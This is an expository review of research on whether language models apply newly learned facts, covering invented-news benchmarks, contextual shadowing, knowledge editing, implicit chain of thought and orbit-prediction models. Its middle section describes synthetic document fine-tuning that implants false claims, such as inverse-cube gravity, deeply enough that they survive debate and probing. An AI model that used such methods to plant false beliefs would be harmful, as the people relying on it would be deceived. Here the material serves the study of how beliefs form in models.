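The order therefore matters unless x = y or x = −y. The definition implies this without stating it, so a model could get 28 by recalling the formula and putting in the numbers, and still be unable to identify when the order matters.

A model's training data probably includes many statements that 4 − 3 is not the same as 3 − 4, but it can't include anything similar about an operation somebody has just invented. The same is true of any new discovery, because people have had little time to write about its consequences.

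### Seventy-five pieces of invented news

Park and colleagues wrote 15 news items in each of five fields and five multiple-choice questions about each item, for a total of 375 questions. Most questions included a wrong answer that would tempt anyone who hadn't heard the news. They wrote nearly all of this by hand because the OpenAI models they tried tended to produce vague news or questions that gave away the answer.

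| Field | Invented news | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The addiplication of x and y is (x + y) × y | What is the addiplication of 3 and 4? | 28 |
| Coding | A new version of NumPy, a Python library, accepts "dim" as another name for "axis" | What does a short program that uses "dim" print? | The column totals |
| Discoveries | A virus called Salmokiller makes raw chicken safe to eat | Is it safe to eat raw chicken? | Yes, if it contains the virus |
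| Leaderboards | A new 1,200-metre tower is the tallest building in the world | Would a 1,000-metre tower be the tallest? | No |
| Events | Puerto Rico has become a US state | Which states have two-word names without "New", "North", "South" or "West"? | Rhode Island and Puerto Rico |

The questions vary in what they test. One only asks who the fastest man over 100 metres is, which the news states outright. A model can guess the answers to some questions. Before it was trained on the news, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered that the break-up of the European Union had surprised most people, although it had no information about such an event.

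The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and every test prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer. The results therefore can't show whether a model could apply the news without writing out its reasoning first. Failures are more informative, because the model had the chance to write down the news and work from it.

Models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt, while the two smallest did poorly even then. For plain fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model to reply with the news when a user asked about the topic of the news. After this, the larger models did much worse in all five fields than they had with the news in the prompt.

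For example, the largest model learned that Git, a program for managing versions of code, had a new AI feature for merging changes. When asked for the command, it wrote that Git had no such feature and chose a wrong answer. A lack of reasoning steps can't explain this, because the model had room to reason and never mentioned the news. Training had taught it to repeat the news when asked for news, which is a different task from answering a question about commands.

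The researchers tested each model at 11 points, starting before training, and reported its best score, which favoured plain fine-tuning. When they used the version from the end of training, accuracy after plain fine-tuning almost always fell to zero. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so these models had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

### Training on questions the model wrote itself

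Park and colleagues then had the models write richer training texts. With the news in its context, a model wrote paraphrases of it, paragraphs about its implications, or questions and answers. To produce the questions and answers, the model wrote ten questions in one conversation and answered each in a separate one, where it was told to reason step by step and to act as if it had already known the news. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one kind of text at a time, without the news in its context, using 1,024 short conversations per news item.

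Training on the questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and coding, it brought the larger models close to the scores they got when the news was in the prompt. Training helped less in the other three fields, including discoveries.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this difference. In the published examples, a mathematics question names the invented operation and a coding question names the software version, so each contains a cue to the relevant news. "Is it safe to eat raw chicken?" doesn't mention Salmokiller, and nearly everything else the model has read suggests the answer is no. To answer as intended, the model has to realise that a recent discovery is relevant. It would have to do the same if someone asked how to clean up plastic without mentioning the enzyme.

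Written reasoning also seems to have played a large part in the successes. In one example, a model had learned that the "fs-sum" of x and y is x² + y. When asked for the fs-sum of 5 and 3, it wrote out the definition, substituted the numbers and chose 28. The answers it was trained on had the same form, so the training may mainly have taught it to write down the new fact when a question called for it. Once the fact was written down, the task was much the same as answering with it in the prompt.

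A model trained on paraphrases had more trouble. It had learned the "sumgit transform", which adds up the first n values of a function and takes the logarithm of the total. If every value is 1, the answer is log n, but the model left out the logarithm and answered n.

The training questions may also have resembled some of the test questions, since the models generated so many about each short news item. One training question was what follows if the sumgit transform of a function is constant, and the model correctly answered that the function's later values must all be zero. The model drew that consequence while it could read the definition, and fine-tuning then stored it. Lampinen and colleagues had similar success when they added written inferences to their training texts. Neither result shows that the model would draw further consequences by itself.

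Addiplication could provide a stricter test if researchers removed every training example that mentions the order of the numbers, then asked the model when the order doesn't matter. To learn whether training alone had prepared the model for the question, they would also have to ask for a direct answer.

When Park and colleagues trained models on questions that other models had written, the results in mathematics and coding were good only if the model being trained was capable enough and the questions were good enough. On the mathematics questions, models with at least 3 billion parameters reached similar accuracy for the same amount of computation. Larger models use more computation per example, so they needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

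### Why stating the news first can prevent learning

Park and colleagues also tried putting the news at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer. Models of every size then learned almost nothing that helped them in the test, with all three kinds of text. They call this effect *contextual shadowing*.

They think it happens because a model learns little from text it can already predict. In standard training, the push towards the correct token is

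1 − p,

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model gives "28" a probability of 2% when it sees only the question about addiplication, and 98% when the definition comes first. The push is 0.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so the same answer teaches the model 49 times as strongly without the definition.

Textbooks usually define a term before using it, and scientific papers usually state their main result in the abstract. If an abstract says that an enzyme stops working below 60 degrees, a model can easily predict a later sentence about the enzyme failing in seawater, because the limit appears earlier in the text. Training on the paper could therefore teach the model to repeat the limit without teaching it to apply the limit when asked about seawater. A short news story that reported only the failure in seawater might teach it more about that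 application.

This may be one way new discoveries differ from older knowledge. Many texts rely on an established fact without stating it first, because their authors expect readers to know it. A new discovery may appear in only a few papers, all of which state it at the beginning. However, Park and colleagues found the effect when they fine-tuned models on short conversations. They regard it as a realistic concern for papers and textbooks, but didn't train models on whole papers or test the effect in pretraining.

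An earlier statement doesn't always interfere with learning. In the experiments with invented couples, models answered two-hop questions better when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. But knowing whom Russ married doesn't help predict where his wife was born, so the second fact was still new to the model when it came up.

In most runs, fine-tuning also had a temporary side effect: as a model got better at answering without the news in the prompt, it got worse at answering with it. Longer training often restored this ability. The problem affected every fine-tuning method, and the researchers couldn't identify its cause. While it lasts, a user who pastes in the original announcement might get a worse answer than before the model was trained on the news.

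### Editing a fact without its consequences

Another way to teach a model a fact is *knowledge editing*, which changes the model's weights directly. It usually treats a fact as a link between a subject and an object. To make a model give Rome as the capital of France, an editor finds the model's internal representation of the subject, France, and adjusts the weights so that this representation leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

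If Rome were the capital of France, many other facts would have to change too, such as where the French parliament meets. Researchers call these changes *ripple effects*. Park and colleagues cite 2023 work by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues as evidence that edited models often get ripple effects wrong and reason incoherently about questions that combine several facts.

More recent editing methods still have this problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested one called AlphaEdit on claims that take several paragraphs to explain. They had to break each explanation into short sentences with a clear subject and object. If they left out too much context, the model couldn't connect the sentences, and if they kept too much, the edits became imprecise. The method often changed one aspect of a claim but didn't produce a coherent belief. Making more edits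 per claim didn't reliably help.

### Forty thousand documents about one claim

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others on Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false claims. They wanted to know whether a model would treat a new claim like its other knowledge, a property they call *belief depth*. For each method, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true.

The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted an earlier event or a technical fact. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

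The other two methods were *prompting*, which put the claim in the context, and *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true. For prompting, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective. For fine-tuning, Claude wrote and then revised about 40,000 documents per claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. At around 500 tokens each, the documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to produce.

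One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). The researchers tested in several ways what the model did with such claims.

| Test | Example | Written reasoning | Result after training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Allowed | The model used most claims consistently, but not the least plausible |
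| Indirect consequence | Describe safety rules for a commercial bakery | Allowed | The claims influenced its answers |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment | Part of the task | The claims influenced its estimates |
| Debate | Defend the claim against Claude over four turns | Allowed | The model kept most claims, but not all of the least plausible |

Prompting did well on the first three tests, but models often gave up the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

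These results show that fine-tuning can do much more than teach a model to repeat a sentence, but not that the model can apply the claim without written reasoning. In a maintenance estimate, for instance, it could write that ovens run at 450°F, then reason from that text that they would wear out sooner. The scores also leave out replies that didn't clearly favour the true or the false version, so they don't measure how often a claim would affect an ordinary answer.

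Models applied a claim widely only when the documents that taught it were varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect consequences and estimates.

Variety might help because it connects the claim to more of what the model already knows. It might also help because varied documents state more of the claim's consequences. The descriptions they were based on included possible implications, and some of the 40,000 documents about baking temperatures may well have discussed bakery safety or oven repairs. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the variety but remove every document about the topics in the test.

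Each document began without the description in context, so the model still had something to learn when the document first mentioned the baking temperature. It saw such first mentions in thousands of different settings. This made contextual shadowing less of a concern, even though a document might state the claim and then apply it.

Beliefs usually began to form after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. But for one of the least plausible claims, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead. A real discovery might take years to receive even 2,000 distinct write-ups.

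Claims took hold better when the original model already gave a higher probability to answers based on them. This probability predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility predicted success less well. A true discovery that fits existing science should therefore be easier to teach than many of these false claims, but one that overturns a basic principle might be as hard to teach as a falsehood.

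It made no clear difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. This suggests that a model wouldn't give a discovery more weight just because a respected laboratory had announced it, though the models that earlier learned to favour one of two sources had seen evidence that it was right.

Applying a discovery like older knowledge also means leaving it out when it isn't relevant. After training on the documents alone, models sometimes mentioned the claim when answering only distantly related questions. The researchers reduced this by mixing in ordinary web text and by starting each generated document with a special marker, which the model could associate with the topic. The models still mentioned the claim somewhat more often than before training.

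### Using a law of gravity and then rejecting it

Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, it would fall to an eighth. Planets couldn't keep stable orbits under such a law, because a small nudge would send a planet drifting into its star or away from it. Someone who really believed in the inverse-cube law should therefore expect to find few planets around other stars.

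Slocum and colleagues report that a model trained on the inverse-cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find such planets and used the false law to solve physics problems. But when they asked the model what was wrong with a text that presented the law, it could identify the law as false.

The model had evidently kept its old physics alongside the new claim, and the wording of a request affected which it used. Wentworth would see this as a case of pieces that don't fit together. But the result doesn't show whether written reasoning is necessary, since the model could write freely in both cases.

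To test whether the trained models were only playing along with the documents, the researchers told a model without this training to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but abandoned the claim when also asked to scrutinise its reasoning. The trained models mostly kept their claims, even when told that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.

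More reasoning didn't make much difference either. Slocum and colleagues taught six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length, and prompted it to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering. They also tried longer time limits, deeper analysis and a fixed number of tokens, up to about 1,200. None of these consistently changed how often the model gave the false answer. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

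One prompt asked for no steps before the response, which is the closest the study comes to testing direct use of a claim. But the model could still explain itself in the response, and the questions were about the claim itself. The answers show that the model could state the claim without thinking first, but not that it could work out what follows from it.

### Signs of belief inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes to check whether the models represented the claims like true statements. They trained the probes on general facts, then applied them as the models read statements about a claim. The models didn't write any reasoning in this test, but they also didn't have to use the claim.

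In models trained on documents, the probes classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, again except for the least plausible claims. This is only modest evidence of belief, because the probes gave similar results when the claims were supplied in a prompt instead, and models often gave up prompted claims under pressure.

In a stricter test, the researchers taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They looked for any single direction in its activations that separated the false claims from true statements, including some they hadn't taught it. They found such a direction for most of the false claims, but not for any about events after the model's training, or for three of the five about earlier events. As far as these probes could detect, the model represented the plausible new claims just like its older knowledge.

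When the probes did detect a difference, they may have picked up on the wording of the generated documents rather than disbelief. These documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. News stories about real discoveries also tend to express surprise, so a model might represent a true discovery differently for the same reason.

### Newer ways to teach news

Methods from 2026 teach models real news, so the new facts don't have to override contrary knowledge. The methods differ in how they prepare a model to use the news.

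*PASTA* (2026) updates a model from news articles in several rounds. Each round continues the model's pretraining, fine-tunes it on example responses, and then trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones. The model's score on a final test of generalisation rose from 0.54 after the first round to 0.65 after the second, then changed little, reaching 0.67 after the sixth. Leaving out any stage lowered the sixth-round score considerably.

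| Training | Score after six rounds |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 0.67 |
| No preference training | 0.35 |
| No continued pretraining | 0.29 |
| No fine-tuning on example responses | 0.16 |

So continuing to train the model on articles isn't enough, as Park and colleagues also found. The last stage gradually taught the model to answer concisely, which leaves less room for written reasoning. But the scores don't separate recalling the news from working out its consequences.

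*RING* (2026) instead teaches a model to search its stored knowledge before answering. The model first trains on 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025. Later stages use questions about some of those documents to teach it to search, and the test consists of 10,000 questions about others. This is a good test of whether practice at recalling some facts helps with facts the model has only read. But every answer includes a recall step, so the method isn't designed to show what a model can do without one.

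*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a model with questions about recent events, in wording that did not appear in its training, and accepts free-form answers. This test can show whether the model has memorised only a particular sentence, but not whether it can work out what the news implies.

To test whether a model applies the enzyme's temperature limit as it applies older knowledge, researchers would need to compare the new enzyme with one that chemists have known for decades. They could train the model on varied documents about the new enzyme, leaving out any that mention the sea or cold water. After checking that the model can state both temperature limits directly, they could ask whether each enzyme would work in the sea, allowing only "yes" or "no". They would need several pairs of enzymes, since a model can guess a single answer. If the model did well only on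 the familiar enzymes, it would be treating the new discoveries differently, but this might be because other texts had already discussed the familiar enzymes in cold water. The researchers would therefore also have to choose old enzymes whose use at sea nobody has written about.

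## Can practice turn reasoned conclusions into direct answers?

Young children add small numbers by counting, and after enough practice they remember that 3 + 4 is 7. If training can change a language model in the same way, whether the model needs written reasoning depends partly on how much practice it has had, and that need may be weak evidence of what the model understands.

### What practice does for people

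Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed that people learn a skill in two stages. At first they know facts about the task and have to interpret them each time they act. Later the knowledge becomes part of procedures they can carry out without consulting the facts. He called this change *knowledge compilation*, which merges a series of steps into one and builds the facts into the steps.

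A beginner solving 3x = 12 may recall that she can divide both sides by the same number, notice that the number in front of x is 3, and then divide 12 by 3. With practice, she divides as soon as she sees the equation. She should be just as quick with 5x = 35, even if she has never seen it, because practice has improved the procedure itself.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued that practice gives people a store of remembered answers rather than a faster method. In his theory, a person stores a separate memory each time she meets a problem. When the problem comes up again, these memories race against the method she started with, and she can give whichever answer arrives first. The more memories she has, the more often one of them beats the method.

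The race explains why practice speeds people up a lot at first and only a little later on. Psychologists describe this pattern with a *power law*,

T = a + bN⁻ᶜ,

where T is the time a person takes after N rounds of practice, a is the fastest time she could ever reach, b is how much she can improve, and c is how quickly she learns.

Suppose a child always takes 2 seconds to count, and a single memory takes 4 seconds on average to come to mind but is equally likely to do so at any moment. Counting is usually faster than one memory, but sometimes the memory comes first. With N memories, the first comes to mind after 4/N seconds on average.

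| Memories of the problem | Average time for the first memory | How often counting wins | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 2.0 seconds |
| 1 | 4.0 seconds | 61% | 1.6 seconds |
| 2 | 2.0 seconds | 37% | 1.3 seconds |
| 4 | 1.0 second | 14% | 0.86 seconds |
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 2% | 0.49 seconds |
| 16 | 0.25 seconds | Under 0.1% | 0.25 seconds |

By the end, doubling the number of memories halves the time, which is a power law with a = 0, b = 4 and c = 1. Each extra memory saves less time than the one before. In Logan's simulations, which used different assumptions about the times, the original method still won 21% of races after 16 encounters with a problem and 16% after 32.

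Later experiments challenged details of Logan's theory. Timothy Rickard had people practise made-up arithmetic and found that they were answering entirely from memory by about the sixtieth time they saw each problem. The power law held for each strategy separately but not for the whole course of practice, which he counted against the theory. Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, also argued that the law applies to each strategy within a task. But Rickard's results agreed with Logan's theory that what people learn is highly specific to the problems they practise.

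People may well both compile a procedure and store answers. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) review evidence that people who start with a rule come to retrieve the answers to problems they have seen repeatedly. A compiled procedure should also work on a new problem, whereas stored answers shouldn't help.

Logan also concluded that "a lack of knowledge rather than a scarcity of resources" limits a beginner. If the same is true of language models, a wrong direct answer may come from too little practice even when the model has plenty of layers.

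### Game programs with and without search

Programs that play board games make the difference between direct and reasoned answers easy to measure. A neural network can choose a move from the position in one pass. The program can also use the network to guide a *search*, in which it tries out moves and replies before choosing, much as a language model writes out its reasoning before answering.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, used its searches to train its network. According to DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, the program started from completely random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how the network was trained to predict the moves the program selected after searching and the winner of each game.

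Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B only 10%. The search looks ahead, finds that A loses a group of stones, and chooses B. Training then makes the network more likely to choose B in that position, and probably in similar ones. The next search starts from a better network and can find things the last one missed, so the network has more to learn.

The fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, and its network alone had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network learned much of what the search had found during training, but adding search still made it far stronger.

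*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained transformers on the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible moves. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in the positions from 10 million games, which produced 15 billion values. The evaluations would have taken one machine about 24 years. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these values without searching. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

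The model can't have done this by memorising the values. Language models are estimated to store 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate it could store about 540 million bits, or one bit for every 28 values. It also played well in positions it had not seen, so what it learned was far more general than a table of answers.

Search still helps in chess too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, which also searches. These come from a different rating list, so we can't subtract 2,895 from them to find how much search adds. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes the transformer as a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish's search, but says a perfect one is still out of reach.

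Better training can narrow the gap. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up but changed how the network represented the values it predicted. On chess puzzles, its network matched AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, when AlphaZero ran 400 simulations per move. Leela's network also plays at grandmaster level in a single pass through its 15 layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100.

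A network with enough practice at chess picks its moves directly and plays far better than general-purpose language models do after writing out their reasoning, though chess is all it can do. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

### Removing the written steps

Language models can also internalise steps that they first learned to write out. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an early method, which trained a model to imitate the internal states of another model that wrote its steps out. The paper compared this to how people who have thoroughly internalised a concept go straight to the conclusion.

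Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They first trained a model to write out its working. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, it wrote 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. They then removed eight more tokens from the start of the working with each pass through the training data, until only the question and answer remained.

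These tests used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. It got every problem right when it wrote out its working.

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Direct answers, ordinary training | Direct answers, after removing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% |

The model trained on 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, or about one in a trillion, so it isn't retrieving stored answers.

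When Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens of working at a time instead of eight, training on seven-digit numbers failed. Removing the working from the end also gave much worse results than removing it from the start. They suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions in the question, whereas the last steps have to fit into the few positions just before the answer. With 11-digit numbers, the model still needed some of the working, but it could drop the rest and still get more than 70% right at four times the speed.

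### What the model learned instead of the steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the internals of a model trained in this way. The model, a two-layer transformer trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers, solved all 1,000 new test problems, while the same transformer with ordinary training solved about 1%.

To find the tens digit of 12 × 34, we add 1 × 4 and 2 × 3 to get 10, write 0 and carry 1. Each digit of a product depends on a sum like this and on the carry from the previous digits. In the successful model, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at various positions in the text. For each digit of the answer, the second layer collected the products that digit depends on. The researchers could also read the running total from the model's internal states, much better than they could with the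 unsuccessful model.

The unsuccessful model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle ones, which depend on the most products. A model with 12 layers failed in the same way. When the researchers trained the two-layer model to predict the running total internally as well as the answer, it reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. Two layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training hadn't found the right weights.

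This is a reason not to infer too much from a failure to answer directly. Someone who tested only the models with ordinary training might have concluded that four-digit multiplication needs written steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a line. It reports that a model with 321 parameters is enough when the products of the digits are laid out in a grid instead. But that model works by repeating a small local step, so it still needs a sequence of steps, even though it doesn't write them out.

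### Training on reasoned answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the steps all at once. (System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking.) They had Llama 2 70B answer questions using intermediate text, kept only the answers it gave consistently, and fine-tuned it to give those answers directly, without the intermediate text. They used no labels showing which answers were correct.

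| Task | Direct answers | With intermediate text | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Following a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

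(For the judging task, the figures show how often the model agreed with people.)

On three tasks, the trained model did better than the method that produced its training answers. The filtering helped, since accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5% without it. Familiarity with the task also helped, since training on the model's own consistent *direct* answers raised the score from 30.0% to 69.5%. After training, replies averaged about 25 tokens on the letter task and about 50 on the coin task, so they may also have included some brief working.

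The training did not help in mathematics. Each problem needs a different chain of calculations, whereas the intermediate text in the other four tasks mostly restated the question, removed a distraction or split a judgement into parts. The training set also had only 7,461 questions, and about 43% of the answers were wrong.

Deng and colleagues had more success with the same set of mathematics problems, using 378,000 training examples and removing the steps gradually. Mistral 7B answered 38% of the problems directly after ordinary training and 51% after gradual removal, compared with 68% when it wrote out its steps. For Phi-3, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%. Gradual removal moves some of this reasoning into the weights, but much less than it does with multiplication, where every problem needs the same steps in the same order.

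### Training towards answers given with more context

Deng and colleagues point out that each stage of their method resembles *context distillation*, which Snell, Klein and Zhong described in 2022. It trains a model to answer without some helpful text as it would answer with that text. In symbols, training moves

p(answer | question) towards p(answer | helpful text, question).

The helpful text can be the model's own reasoning, as in Yu's experiments, or a document. Suppose a model gives a probability of 95% to the answer that the enzyme won't work in the sea when the chemists' paper is in its context, but 30% when it isn't. Training the model without the paper on the answer it gave with the paper should bring the 30% closer to 95%.

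Later training methods differ in what they move into the weights. Training on Park and colleagues' questions and answers put the news into the weights, but the model still had to write out its reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues rewarded direct answers, which worked mainly for facts the models had already stored. Neither method put both a new fact and the reasoning about it into the weights, which a direct answer about the enzyme would require.

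### New problems and longer ones

The trained models do more than repeat practised answers. The last-letter model trained on only 200 examples and solved 98% of 200 new ones. The reply-judging model's agreement with human experts also rose, from 28% to 72%, on a second test with questions from a different source. Logan's theory of practice would not predict these results, which look more like Anderson's compiled procedures.

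There is much less evidence about problems of other lengths. Deng and colleagues trained and tested each model on numbers of the same length, so we don't know whether the nine-digit model could multiply ten-digit numbers, or even three-digit ones. A child who has learned long multiplication can do both. The model might have learned a procedure that works for only one length, which would be more than memorising answers but less general than the method taught in school.

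However much it practises, a model with a fixed number of layers probably can't directly answer which of five cups hides a ball after an arbitrarily long list of swaps. This limit doesn't apply to multiplication, because circuits of fixed depth can do it.

### Lack of practice or lack of understanding

GPT-2 Small could at first multiply nine-digit numbers only by writing out the steps. After training that removed those steps, it could give the answer directly. It learned nothing new about how multiplication works during this second stage, so any competence it had in multiplication afterwards was already there before. Its earlier need for written steps was therefore a sign of too little practice.

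A direct answer can also come from someone who understands less than a person who has to work it out. A child who counts out 3 + 4 on her fingers shows that she knows what adding is, while a child who has memorised the sums may answer faster with no idea why the answer is 7. On Logan's theory, most adults also recall simple sums from memory. We credit them with understanding addition because they could still count if they had to.

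The sceptic can reply that understanding should extend to cases nobody has practised. In one task, GPT-2 Small needed hundreds of thousands of examples before it could answer without intermediate steps, whereas a chemist can answer a question about enzymes in cold water without first rehearsing thousands like it. If a model has to practise each kind of question before it can answer directly, its direct answers show how its developers trained it rather than the understanding the sceptic was asking for.

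This reply is a strong argument against anyone who offers trained direct answers as proof of understanding. It is weaker evidence that a model which needs steps lacks understanding, because the chemist has also had practice. She hasn't practised on the new enzyme, but she has spent years working out how temperature affects enzymes, on paper and in the laboratory, which is probably why she can answer at once.

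A fair test would give a model the same background by training it to work out in writing where several hundred familiar enzymes would fail, then gradually removing the written steps. After that, researchers would teach it the new enzyme's temperature limit, in documents that never mention the sea, and ask for a direct answer. A model that had learned to apply a general procedure without writing out the steps should answer correctly. The small models trained on invented facts give some reason to expect failure, since they could use a fact as the second of two steps only if they had practised using that particular fact that way.

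## What discoveries made by models show about their understanding

When a mathematician proves a theorem after a month of work, the proof is good evidence that she understands the field, even though she usually couldn't have said at the start whether the theorem was true. A discovery that a language model makes after hours of written reasoning may likewise be good evidence that it understands the field. If models make no discoveries, as Patel complained in early 2025, a lack of understanding is only one possible reason.

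### A missing activity

In *LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay that starts from Patel's question, Gwern suggests that models lack something people do rather than something people know. People keep thinking when nobody has asked them anything, and an idea may come to them about a subject they haven't considered for years. A language model normally runs only when prompted, and then it works on that prompt. It also can't learn from its own thoughts, because its weights stay fixed. Gwern compares this to amnesia and knows of nobody who produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories.

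Gwern proposes filling the gap with a program that picks two facts from a store and prompts a model to look for a connection. It then uses a second prompt to score the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good ideas to the store, where it can combine them with others.

Checking every pair of a million facts would take almost 16,000 years at one pair a second, and a random draw would hardly ever pair the paper on the enzyme with the paper on the plastic. Gwern accepts that nearly all pairs are useless and guesses that such daydreaming could make a model's work up to 20 times as expensive. Choosing facts that seem related would save money, but the most valuable connections may be between facts that seem unrelated.

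If Gwern is right, the lack of discoveries was weak evidence about what models understood. But the program also needs a model that can recognise a good idea, which takes some understanding. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a similar ability in an open model with 20 billion parameters. The model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did and Lorentz's theory of the aether did not. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers disguised them.

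The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it recalled the history. However, two of the five cases were constructed for the test, and the model still got 83% of those right with the names in place. The names may therefore have helped partly by indicating what the theories were about. The test covered only five cases and one fairly small model, so it can't settle the matter.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

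In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions much easier to predict. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits would also have learned Newton's law.

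Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each was a list of the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the model had to predict the next positions. For new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed where they were.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. Five samples of these predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

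F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't include the distance at all. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

One objection is that the model couldn't have known the planets' masses. A sun pulls harder on a heavy planet than on a light one, but both follow nearly the same orbit, so their positions don't reveal which is heavier. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of its mass. In the larger test, they included two true forces from every system tested. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses, and it failed too.

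The results show that the model had no consistent law of gravity it could use. They don't show that it used a different law for each of the five samples, because the formula above can only vary between about 0.54 and 1 times a constant, and so may just be a bad fit to scattered predictions.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models that could reason in writing, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions and gave the force at ten of them, without identifying these numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, so they probably had trouble recognising that it applied. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

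### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the first result partly to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance.

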